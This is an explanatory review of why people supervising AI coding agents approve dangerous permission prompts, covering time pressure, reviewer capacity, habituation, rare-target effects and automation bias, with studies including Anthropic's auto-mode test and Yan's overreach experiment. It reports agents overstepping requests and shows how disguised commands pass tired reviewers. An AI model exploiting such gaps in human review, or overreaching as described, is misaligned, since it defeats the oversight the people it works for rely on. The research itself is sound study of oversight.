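Supervisors can end up skipping checks just when checking matters most. In one calculation, risky drafts become more common, and the extra checking and repairs lengthen the queue. The chance of error at which a draft gets checked then rises from about 11% to 33%, so a draft with a 20% chance of an error, which would have been checked before, now goes straight through. An organisation that watches only its waiting times could miss the problem, because skipping checks keeps the queue short.

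Both explanations account for skipped checks, so distinguishing between them requires looking at which requests reviewers skip. A reviewer who is short of capacity but still thinks clearly should skip the requests with the lowest risk, while a reviewer in opportunistic control may skip a dangerous request because it looks familiar.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

Cummings and Mitchell write that performance degrades significantly when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. Lee, Kolling and Lewis traced the figure to a 1978 study by Schmidt in their 2011 paper, *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*. Schmidt modelled air traffic controllers' work as a queue and found that the average delay rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. In 2007 Cummings and Guerlain found that people who redirected cruise missiles in a control task performed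 significantly worse above 70%. A 2010 study by Cummings and colleagues, in which operators worked with planning software to control several unmanned aircraft, found the same effect.

Schmidt's result concerns delay, and any queue would produce something similar. In the basic queueing formula, the average wait rises smoothly from 1.9 times the average decision length when the supervisor is busy 65% of the time to 3 times at 75%. A designer would set the limit at 50% if the longest tolerable average wait were one decision length, or at 80% if it were four. The two later studies are better evidence that people perform worse under heavy load, though they share a lead researcher and both involve military control tasks.

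Lee and colleagues looked at errors directly. They had 28 people, none with experience of air traffic control, set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. Breaks of about 8 to 30 seconds alternated with longer periods of continuous work. The researchers calculated utilisation from the start of each break, so it was low just after a break and climbed to 90% by the end of the work period. Errors increased along a straight line:

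probability of error = 0.235 + 0.136 × utilisation

This comes to 28% at a utilisation of one third, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%, with no sudden change at 70%. The test is inconclusive because overall utilisation was always about 90% and nobody worked at a steady 50% for comparison. Still, it suggests that 70% is more a sensible safety margin than a point at which judgement breaks down. Developers who oversee software agents may need a different margin, since the time their decisions take varies more and their agents can usually wait.

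Keeping supervisors' workload below their limit would not prevent every failure. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) notes that air traffic controllers also made errors in traffic of low to moderate complexity, and warns that too little work can be as harmful as too much. A lack of time cannot explain these errors, but they do not show that quiet periods are riskier per hour, because controllers may spend more of their time in them.

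### A reviewer whose accuracy declines

The calculations so far treat capacity as constant, but experience suggests that it falls over a day of review. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, relays the programmer Simon Willison's remark that after running four agents in parallel until 11 in the morning, "you're wiped out for the day". Some queueing models allow for changes in capacity. In *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009), the time a person needs for a task depends on how busy the person has been. The idea comes from the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, according to which performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then declines. In this model, the number of tasks a person can complete depends partly on when the system releases each one.

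Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, lets the reviewer's accuracy decline instead of speed. The model has two parts. A guard, which is software that scores each proposed action for risk, lets actions with low scores run and escalates the others to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the probability of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far (ℓ):

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

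The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the capacity C. Each further review lowers the probability of catching one by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20%. For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews would catch every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases such as disguised deletion commands. Turan had labelled 83 as dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should never be allowed. Turan then varied the score at which the guard escalates to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

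| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, sending every action to a human reviewer is less safe than sending only some, because reading harmless requests makes the reviewer less reliable. At a capacity of 25, the best guard setting escalates 80 of the 125 actions. Some of the 45 that run without review are dangerous, but the reviewer has fewer requests to read and catches enough additional dangerous actions among the 80 to more than make up for them. If the guard escalated even fewer actions, the dangerous ones it missed would outweigh this gain.

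The best setting still sends the reviewer far more than 25 requests, because this guard judges hard cases poorly and even a tired reviewer catches some of what it would miss. Turan also compared settings assuming a reviewer who never tires, with a forbidden action that runs weighted 50 times as heavily as an unnecessary escalation. The guard then did best by escalating almost everything.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve, including the 2-point slope and the 20% floor, and says that the main result follows from that assumption, so it is not a finding about real reviewers. The curve also leaves out recovery, so a reviewer who takes a long break resumes at the same low reliability. In Lee and colleagues' air traffic task, by contrast, errors did not build up from one work period to the next, even though breaks lasted at most half a minute. But their trials took no more than 20 minutes, so they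 provide little evidence about a full day of approvals.

The label "dangerous" is uncertain too, because it reflects one person's judgement. To see how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model classify the actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. The three roles agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The cautious role classified 45 actions as safe, and the pragmatic role classified 87 as safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these roles did.

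The case against escalating everything requires that an extra request lower the reviewer's accuracy on later requests enough to outweigh the chance of catching something dangerous in the extra one. It does not depend on Turan's exact numbers. Turan proposes to measure the curve with human reviewers.

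## The view that repetition wears out review

According to the third explanation, supervisors stop reading requests closely, even with time to spare, because almost every request is harmless and looks much like the last. A developer who has approved 200 test runs and file edits without regret expects the next request to be fine and only glances at it. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

A developer who reviews many requests also learns, correctly, that they are nearly always safe. A break would cure the tiredness that the word "fatigue" suggests, but it would not undo this learning. A permission prompt waits for an answer, so a developer who approves it after one second has usually chosen to answer that quickly. This is the main reason to doubt that speed is the root cause.

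Three psychological effects could produce such approvals. They need different remedies because one depends on how requests look, another on how often requests are dangerous, and the third on how much the reviewer trusts the agent.

### Habituation

Habituation is a weakening response to something that is repeated. When a new warning matches people's memory of earlier ones, they rely on that memory and look less closely at the new warning.

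Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 students for three weeks. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked three unfamiliar apps on their own phones. Before each installation, the app store displayed a warning listing the app's requested permissions. The students had instructions to reject any app with one of four permissions on its list, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had passed a quiz on them. The warnings always looked the same for one group and kept changing in appearance for the other.

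Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at first. By the end, the group that saw changing warnings rejected 76%, while the group that saw identical warnings rejected only 55%.

The students saw about five warnings a day, at times of their own choosing, and about a third listed a forbidden permission. Review can therefore get worse even when requests are few and often risky. The gap of 21 percentage points between the two groups is not explained by students learning that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, because both groups had that experience.

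In a companion experiment, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them 260 warnings a day for a working week. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

Evidence from medicine gives less support to the habituation account. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders in electronic health records, such as prompts to offer a vaccine. If exposure alone dulled the response, clinicians should have accepted new reminders less often over time. Acceptance fell this way for only one of six new reminders, which concerned flu vaccination, and the drop was probably seasonal.

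Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given reminder with each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Workload, measured by the number of patients a clinician saw, had no visible effect on acceptance.

Ancker and colleagues concluded that clinicians struggle to pick out the useful reminders among many useless ones, and found no sign that they become desensitized over time. Their data can't settle the matter, because the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have long since stopped responding to novelty. The records also don't show which reminders the clinicians were right to ignore, or how rushed they were. For coding agents, the result suggests that asking about the same command repeatedly may do more harm than asking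 about many different ones.

### Rare targets

People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people found 58% of the targets when half the displays contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did. They also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare (0.4% instead of 2%), so they had become more inclined to answer that nothing was there. The same people took part in both conditions, so differences in ability cannot explain the result.

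The effect is larger when targets are even rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers are also susceptible to this effect.

Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) point out in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* that people also answer "absent" faster when targets are rare. A developer who approves requests within a second may therefore look rushed without being short of time, and no one could tell the difference from a log of response times.

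Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some think that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, or stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* instead proposes that people's minds wander when little happens. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, it is also unclear how expectations of rarity combine with speed and stress. Supervisors of fast agents face that combination.

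These experiments used pictures, in which a target is recognisable once someone looks at it. A developer can read every word of a dangerous command and still not recognise the danger, so the percentages do not apply to permission prompts. The effect probably runs in the same direction, because people searching pictures and developers reviewing prompts both decide how hard to look before they know whether there is anything to find.

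### Automation bias

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe automation bias as the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike habituation, it can affect the first request. A permission prompt makes this bias more likely because the agent has already chosen a command and the developer only has to agree.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes close to testing this view. In its experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, including attempts to buy travel insurance, read private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet.

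The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven overreaching actions. Twelve of them allowed the deletion, and 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport. Each participant answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so neither long repetition nor the rarity of overreach explains these approvals well.

Trust in the assistant is a better explanation, but the experiment does not isolate it. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, especially the call to check on a flight. A stricter test would have a second group judge the same actions without a proposal from the assistant. If that group chose fewer of them, the proposal itself would be influencing people.

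### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest test with a coding agent alongside its August 2026 announcement about auto mode. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

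The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's AI check blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals allow a full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed only the commands that auto mode let through, they would have caught 6 of 116, or about 5%. They did worst on the commands that auto mode missed, so reviewers like these would have added little as a second check.

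Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed the same. Habituation could explain this drop, but it accounts for few of the misses, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start. If they had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and more than 870 would still have got through.

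The testers may have formed the habit earlier, by clicking through thousands of prompts in previous work. They may also have expected no danger, in which case the rare-target effect would apply from the first prompt. Either explanation would support the view that repetition is the cause, though the repetition would have happened before the study.

Other possible causes have nothing to do with repetition. The code was not the testers' own, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Some may not have understood the commands. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", although its chart, reproduced by Simon Willison, calls them "developers". The wording of the prompts is a less likely cause. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in production tools show a raw command on a single line, which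 tells the user little. But auto mode, which works from the user's messages and the agent's commands, detected most of the dangerous commands.

Time pressure could also explain the missed commands. Anthropic does not report how it paid the testers or whether they had a time limit. If they earned a fixed sum per task, reading for longer lowered their hourly pay, and they would have hurried from the first prompt. The experiment did not vary time pressure, so it can't show how many more commands unhurried testers would have caught.

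Even the decline during sessions is open to doubt, because testers who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts. The group that saw the dangerous command after 50 prompts would then contain more careless people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned the command's position among testers who all completed sessions of the same length, which would rule this out.

Anthropic also sells the product it was testing, and the results supported a decision that lets customers run its agents for longer, so the head-to-head comparison needs independent replication. The finding that people approve too much is easier to accept because independent surveys also suggest it. But it describes how hurried or indifferent reviewers behave and doesn't show how well careful ones can do. Anthropic wrote in its earlier article on auto mode that switching to it would be "arguably a regression"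 for someone who approves every action carefully.

### How users treat prompts at work

According to Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% the company reported earlier. This rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3 requests in 100 deserved a refusal.

The contrast with plans is stronger evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. Similar users with similar deadlines are therefore willing to refuse, so it is hard to attribute their approvals to general haste. Plans are rarer than prompts, but users can also read them as ordinary prose, and rejecting one may just be a way of asking for changes. A developer with limited time might also sensibly spend it on the plan and approve the individual steps with little scrutiny, as the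 capacity view would predict.

Many users have switched at least some of the prompts off:

- 62% have turned off permission checks at some point, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions to the computer)
- 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking
- 48% have a rule so broad that it lets the agent run practically anything
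- 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks off

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval, which switches off the prompts, played a part in 80 cases, and uninformative prompts in 31. A request to run "setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Repetition and poor information probably reinforce each other, since people have less reason to keep reading prompts that tell them little.

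Developers give several reasons for reading less. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee clicked through repeated prompts without looking closely, which fits habituation. Another said there were too many to go through, which sounds more like a shortage of capacity. A third interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of being faster.

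Knowing about the danger does not seem to restore attention. Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. These results do not show that knowledge makes people careless, but they do suggest that warning people about past incidents is a weak remedy.

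### Predictions that separate the three explanations

Suppose a developer reviews 100 requests, one every 30 seconds, and two of them are dangerous. An experimenter could change only the pace by sending one request every two minutes, only the number by sending 50 requests with one dangerous, or only the proportion of dangerous requests by making 20 of the 100 dangerous. The three explanations predict different effects on the share of dangerous requests that the developer catches.

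| Change | Time shortage changes control | Capacity runs out | Repetition wears out review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same requests, more slowly | Rises, with more thorough checks | Rises until the backlog is gone, then levels off | Hardly changes |
| Fewer requests, same pace and same share dangerous | Hardly changes | Hardly changes, unless a backlog was building up | Rises if habituation is the cause |
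| Dangerous requests more common, same number and pace | Hardly changes | Stays the same or falls, because dangerous requests take longer to judge | Rises if rarity is the cause |

Making dangerous requests more common is the most useful test, because a shortage of capacity and the rare-target effect could change the result in opposite directions. Sending fewer requests is less decisive. In Turan's model, for example, accuracy falls as the number of reviews rises, so a shorter session would help there too. Automation bias would persist through all three changes unless the additional dangerous requests led the developer to trust the agent less.

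Existing studies test these predictions only in part. The students in Vance and colleagues' experiment got worse even with five warnings a day, so a slow pace does not prevent the decline, although a faster one might have steepened it. As predicted, people in the search experiments did better when targets were common. But planting extra targets may not be the best remedy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

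Yan partly tested the effect of sending fewer requests. In one group, an automatic check handled 8 of the 18 actions and passed on the other 10, including all seven cases of overreach. Overreach therefore made up 70% of these participants' prompts, compared with 39% for people asked to review all 18 actions. They still blocked slightly less of it (53.9% against 59.6%). But 18 prompts are too few to wear anyone out, and overreach was common in both groups, so the repetition view would not predict much improvement here.

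The explanations can also be true together. In Hollnagel's model, people who are short of time fall back on habit. Months of harmless requests give developers a habit of approving, so haste might do a great deal of damage where dangerous requests are rare but little where they are common. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary both the pace and the share of dangerous requests in the same study. Observing a product that filters out harmless requests would not be enough, because its users see fewer prompts, at longer intervals, with a larger share of dangerous ones. If they caught more dangerous requests, any of the three explanations could account for the improvement.

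## What experiments show about control modes under time pressure

According to Hollnagel's model, people should move through the control modes one step at a time, and a shortage of time should push them into lower modes. The evidence for the first prediction is fairly good, although it comes mainly from one study. The evidence for the second is thinner because most of the experiments did not vary the time available.

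### One step at a time

In 2001 Stanton and colleagues ran what they considered the first independent test of the model. They had 96 people, three-quarters of them students, run a simulated gas network for about an hour in 24 teams of four, with each person controlling one area. Gas flowed in at a constant rate, but customers' demand could change at any moment, and the operator found out only afterwards. The operator then had to keep the pressure between 10 and 38 bar by drawing on stored gas or changing the inflow.

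The cheapest solutions required the two operators to coordinate, because changes to the total flow carried heavy financial penalties. If demand rose in the north and fell in the south, for instance, they could make opposite adjustments and leave the total unchanged.

A researcher then watched the recordings and assigned each minute to one of the four modes. The table shows the number of changes from one mode to another.

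| Change between | Towards less control | Towards more control |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic and tactical | 17 | 5 |
| Tactical and opportunistic | 87 | 77 |
| Opportunistic and scrambled | 44 | 45 |
| Strategic and opportunistic (skips tactical) | 2 | 0 |
| Tactical and scrambled (skips opportunistic) | 3 | 0 |
| Strategic and scrambled (skips both) | 0 | 0 |

Only 5 of the 280 changes skipped a mode. If teams had picked each new mode at random, in proportion to how often they entered it, roughly 60 changes would have skipped one. All five went downwards, which might mean that people can lose control suddenly but regain it only gradually, though five cases are too few to tell. Teams changed mode about once every five minutes and showed no steady decline over the hour.

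The main doubt concerns the coding. A second researcher coded three of the 24 tapes, and the two sets of codes had a rank correlation of 0.793. This means the two researchers put the minutes in a similar order, from more control to less, but it does not measure how often they chose the same mode. The correlation could be high even if one coder was consistently stricter.

Coding whole minutes may also make the sequence look more orderly than it was. If a team plans calmly for half a minute and then panics, a coder who must pick one mode for that minute might pick opportunistic control, which lies in between, and the record would not show the sudden drop. Stanton and colleagues found no direct moves between strategic and scrambled control, and they mention the "vagaries of the categorisation scheme" as one possible reason. The other is that conditions never changed fast enough to cause such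 a move.

Some researchers doubt that people are in only one mode at a time. *Cognitive Control Dynamics for Reaching a Satisficing Performance in Complex Dynamic Situations*, a review of research on tasks such as piloting and air traffic control, argues that several cognitive modes can operate in parallel and that the balance between them shifts. For example, a developer might plan the next stage of a project while approving file edits out of habit, and a researcher who recorded only one mode for that period would miss the other.

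### How much depends on one judgement

The pilot study by Lindbom and colleagues shows how sensitive such coding can be. They tested their protocol on two groups of eleven Swedish fire officers. Each group acted as the headquarters staff in two exercises, one on a plane crash with 85 passengers and one on an accident with a truck carrying hazardous goods.

For every five-minute interval, an evaluator noted whether the group sought information, compared options, followed a procedure or let an interruption derail its plans. The protocol scored each mode using these four observations and the group's questionnaire answers, then selected the mode with the highest score.

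One group stayed in tactical control throughout the plane crash exercise. The other hovered around opportunistic control and spent three five-minute intervals in scrambled control. In the truck exercise, which came second, both groups were in tactical control most of the time. These modes matched the instructors' impressions that the second exercise went better and that the steadier group generally did better.

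One of the scrambled classifications depended on a single judgement by the evaluator. Between minutes 30 and 35 of the plane crash, the struggling group had trouble passing information around, and the evaluator recorded that it sought none. This gave scores of 0.56 for scrambled, 0.45 for tactical and 0.42 for opportunistic control. Lindbom and colleagues acknowledge that "no information seeking" was difficult to distinguish from "not observed". If the evaluator had ticked "not observed", the scrambled score would have dropped to 0.31, and the same five minutes would have been classified as tactical.

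No second evaluator checked the codes, and the two groups did not face the same pressure. The people running the exercises wanted participants to feel stressed, so they made the scenario harder for a group that was coping well. The struggling group also received its first questionnaire in English, which its members found hard to understand.

One group dropped from tactical to scrambled control between one interval and the next, with no opportunistic control recorded in between. The group may still have passed through opportunistic control, because the teams on the gas network changed mode about every five minutes, and a record in five-minute steps can easily miss a brief spell.

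The protocol cannot show that a lack of time causes scrambled control, because it identifies the mode partly by whether there was enough time. The questionnaire asks whether the group had enough time, and a "no" counts towards scrambled and opportunistic control. To test the cause, an experimenter would have to vary the available time and measure the mode without using time as a criterion.

### Changing the time limit

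Stanton and colleagues compared teams in one room with teams in separate rooms linked by telephone and video, but did not vary time pressure. Half the teams in each arrangement saw a three-dimensional picture of pipes, valves and storage tanks, and the other half saw a hexagon whose shape showed how far six measures, such as pressure and stored gas, were from their best values.

The teams in separate rooms with the 3D picture spent the most time in scrambled control. The difference was statistically significant compared with both groups of same-room teams, but not with the separate-room teams with the hexagon. The separate-room teams with the hexagon spent more time in opportunistic control than those with the 3D picture, and less time in tactical control than the same-room teams. The study had only six teams in each of its four conditions, so it could have missed smaller differences.

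People in separate rooms sometimes said nothing to each other for the first few minutes and then acted alone. Time pressure may have contributed, since telephoning a colleague takes longer than speaking across a table. But Stanton and colleagues did not measure how rushed people felt, so their results cannot separate the effects of haste from those of poor communication.

Feigh and colleagues varied the time available to sixteen students with no scheduling experience, who each played the manager of a small airline with 4 aircraft and 12 to 16 flights. Bad weather or a maintenance problem disrupted the timetable, and the student had to find a new one that stranded as few passengers as possible. Each student solved four such problems, with time limits of 18, 13, 8 and 3 minutes in varying order.

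After each problem, the students rated their control mode on a scale from 1 (scrambled) to 10 (strategic), with opportunistic control at 4 and tactical control at 7. They gave lower ratings with 3 minutes than with 13 or 18. Ratings did not differ reliably between any other pair of time limits, so cutting the time from 18 minutes to 8 had no detectable effect. People may keep their usual way of working until time is very short, or 16 students may have been too few to reveal a smaller shift. The ratings also differed between problems, so the time limit was not the only influence.

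The students' self-ratings are a weak measure of their control mode. The researchers had explained the four modes beforehand, and the students knew how long they had. A student who failed to finish in 3 minutes might call the attempt scrambled because it failed, regardless of how they had chosen their actions.

The students' behaviour is some evidence that does not depend on self-ratings. Some useful information had to be found outside the computer, which took extra time, much as a real manager has to call a colleague for a repair estimate. Students with more time consulted more of this information (a correlation of 0.65). This fits the model, in which hurried people look for less information, but it also fits the capacity view. A student with 3 minutes may skip a slow source because there is no time for it, while still thinking about the problem in the same way as before.

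The time limit had a weak overall effect on the quality of the solutions, though the students did worse with 8 minutes than with 13. Many of the poor solutions came from students who rated their control as scrambled. Others came from students who reported opportunistic control with 8 minutes, or tactical control with 3 or 13 minutes.

In a final problem with an 8-minute limit, the students learned after two minutes that a bomb threat had forced an aircraft to divert. Ten of the 16 said they changed mode during this problem. Their ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration rose, but the average control mode did not change significantly. A surprise may push some people into a cruder mode and prompt others to stop and plan, and these opposite changes could cancel out in the average.

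A 2004 study by Jobidon and colleagues, cited by Feigh and colleagues, also linked time pressure to lower control modes and poorer performance in tasks where the situation kept changing. In *Strategy Selection in Teams* (2022), Paladugu, Nijveldt and colleagues varied the time demands on two-person teams in a simulated search-and-retrieve task and found that the teams shifted modes to maintain their performance. Changing modes under time pressure can therefore be a successful adaptation. Feigh and Pritchett, writing about support systems for airline operations, call time constraints a major factor in the mode people adopt. The rescheduling experiment supports that claim mainly for very short time limits.

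### Time or mental capacity?

Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich examined what links a harder task to a change of control mode in *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (2026). They had 37 people play an air traffic control game in three sessions, at four levels of task demand. The players filled in questionnaires about their control mode and how much mental capacity they felt they had available.

As the task became more demanding, players felt they had less capacity, and players who felt this way reported less planning. Statistically, this feeling helped explain the effect of task demand on control mode. As players gained experience over the three sessions, they felt they had more capacity and moved towards control modes that involved more planning.

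This result connects the first two explanations of why supervision fails. A heavy workload may use up a supervisor's capacity, and the supervisor may then switch to a cruder way of choosing what to do. If so, lightening the load and extending the deadline could both restore planning. The evidence for this sequence is indirect because the players reported both their own capacity and their own mode. Someone who had just lost track of several aircraft might rate both low.

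Planful control modes were associated with better performance when players felt they had plenty of capacity and the task was complex, but performance declined when players chose these modes despite feeling short of capacity. Similarly, students who tried to work tactically in 3 minutes produced poor solutions. Requiring hurried reviewers to analyse every request in full could therefore backfire. They might do better with a short procedure that fits the time they have.

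### Crews that made their own time

The flight-simulator study by Woltjer and colleagues suggests that control also affects how much time people have. Professional airline crews flew a simulated Boeing 747 towards a landing. A wind shift forced them to break off the approach, the autopilot stopped following the set heading, and a bird strike then knocked out one engine and damaged two others. The crews had to manage the engines while preparing a second approach.

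The researchers assigned control modes to nine crews for each of these two tasks. Separately, three industry experts had scored each crew by the share of expected actions it carried out.

| Task | Mainly tactical or strategic crews | Mainly opportunistic or scrambled crews |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the engines | 62% of expected actions (3 crews) | 34% (6 crews) |
| Flying the second approach | 63% (6 crews) | 25% (3 crews) |

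These averages, calculated from the published scores, probably exaggerate the difference. Woltjer and colleagues selected only crews from the upper and lower ends of the experts' scores. The experts' list for the second approach also included planning items, such as reviewing the options and holding a briefing, so a crew that planned would tend to get both a higher mode and a higher score. The researchers ran no statistical test, because they did not regard the two scales as comparable.

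All the crews met the same events but ended up with different amounts of time. One crew took time to run its procedures and evaluate its options before approaching the runway again. The researchers classified its control during the approach as mainly strategic, and it scored 75%. Another crew turned back towards the runway early and left itself too little time to deal with the engines. Its control became scrambled, and it scored 14% on the engines and 13% on the approach. A third crew managed the engines opportunistically and scored 29%, but it made time for the approach and scored 75% there.

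Poor control can cause a shortage of time as well as result from it, as Hollnagel's model predicts. Observing rushed crews in low control modes therefore cannot show which came first. The problem is worse in this study because the researchers assigned each crew's mode based on how much time the crew seemed to have.

Developers can often gain time by pausing some of their agents, but a person who is responding only to the latest prompt may not think of it.

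In a second experiment, crews flying a simulated Airbus A330 out of Amsterdam had engine trouble and a lightning strike while a storm approached the airport, and they had to choose where to land. In the first five minutes after deciding to abandon the flight, planning made up 76% of the activities of crews that landed in Brussels, compared with 52% for crews that returned to Amsterdam. Between then and the last five minutes before they chose an airport, the Brussels crews needed only 23 more planning activities, compared with 90 for the Amsterdam crews.

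Several of the Amsterdam crews became absorbed in immediate problems, such as the engines and the descent. They discussed where to land only when they were close to the airport, and the bad weather there was another surprise. Early planning seems to have saved work later. The experts also gave the Brussels crews higher scores for anticipating events. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because one of the six scored items gave crews credit for not landing in Amsterdam.

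### A test for people who supervise AI agents

Gas operators, airline managers and pilots decide what to do themselves, whereas a developer who supervises an AI agent mostly judges decisions the agent has already made. The experiments above did not test this kind of supervision. The rescheduling task comes closest to self-paced review, since the students could divide a fixed amount of time as they liked. The gas network task is more like management by exception, because demand kept changing while the operators thought.

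Research on people working with AI sometimes uses "control modes" in a different sense. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) examines how people switch between modes defined by how much of a shared task they delegate. How much a person delegates need not reflect how carefully they plan, so someone who approves every step may still be choosing almost at random.

To test Hollnagel's control modes with coding agents, an experimenter would first measure how long each developer needs to judge typical requests when unhurried. A developer who needs 40 seconds could then review similar sets of requests with an average of 80, 40, 20 and 10 seconds per request. A deadline for the whole set would be more realistic than a countdown on each prompt, and it would let developers decide where to spend their time. The experimenter would also ask developers how much time they felt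 they had, but would not use their answers to assign a mode.

Researchers could instead infer the mode from which requests the developer refuses. Each set would include requests designed to distinguish the modes, as in the table below. The last request in the table resembles the "cleanup" script that deleted a database with missing records.

| Request | Strategic | Tactical | Opportunistic | Scrambled |
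|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, with an alarming name | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | No pattern |
| Dangerous, with a routine name | Refuses | Refuses | Approves | No pattern |
| Harmless, with an alarming name | Approves | Approves | Refuses | No pattern |
| Passes the checklist, but is dangerous because of an earlier event | Refuses | Approves | Approves | No pattern |

The experimenter could detect scrambled control by repeating some requests, since a developer who chooses at random will often contradict an earlier answer. A developer who approves everything would be consistent but would fit none of the columns. Approving everything even without a deadline would suggest that the developer was worn out by reviewing rather than rushed.

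*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) used a related method in a more basic task. Its 60 participants developed habitual action sequences and also had to perform actions that either matched the habit or conflicted with it. The conflicting cases are the informative ones because habit and deliberate choice lead to different answers. The requests with misleading names would serve the same purpose.

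If control breaks down in the order the model predicts, shorter time limits should first cause errors on requests that pass the checklist, then errors on requests with misleading names, and finally contradictory answers. If lack of capacity alone explains the errors, developers would leave more requests unjudged or skip the slowest checks, but misleading names should not affect the requests they have time to examine.

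The experimenter would need to follow each developer separately. Suppose that at 20 seconds per request, half of the developers still planned carefully while the other half chose at random. The group's average would fall in the middle and might look like a gradual decline, even if each developer who changed had gone straight from strategic to scrambled control.

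## At what action rate supervision fails

The Contextual Control Model gives no action rate at which supervisors become reactive. Refineries, chemical plants and pipelines have needed a similar threshold for decades, because a fault can fill an operator's screen with alarms within minutes. They generally use EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation.

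### Alarm limits in control rooms

An alarm in these documents is a signal that requires a response. The operator has to work out what has gone wrong, correct it and check that the correction worked. The table below paraphrases the main limits for one operator, as collected in the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021).

| Alarms in ten minutes | Average gap | Meaning |
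|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | Target for normal operation |
| 2 | 5 minutes | Less than ideal; a higher long-term average counts as poor |
| 10 | 1 minute | Highest acceptable peak in ISA-18.2; anything above it is an alarm flood |
| 20 | 30 seconds | Highest tolerable peak in EEMUA 191 |

An alarm flood ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Under ISA-18.2, floods should take up less than 1% of the time.

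The target of one alarm in ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess the situation, act and see the process recover. The operator probably spends much of this time waiting for a tank to cool or pressure to fall. A developer usually sees the result of a command within seconds, so the target would be far too strict for most of an agent's actions.

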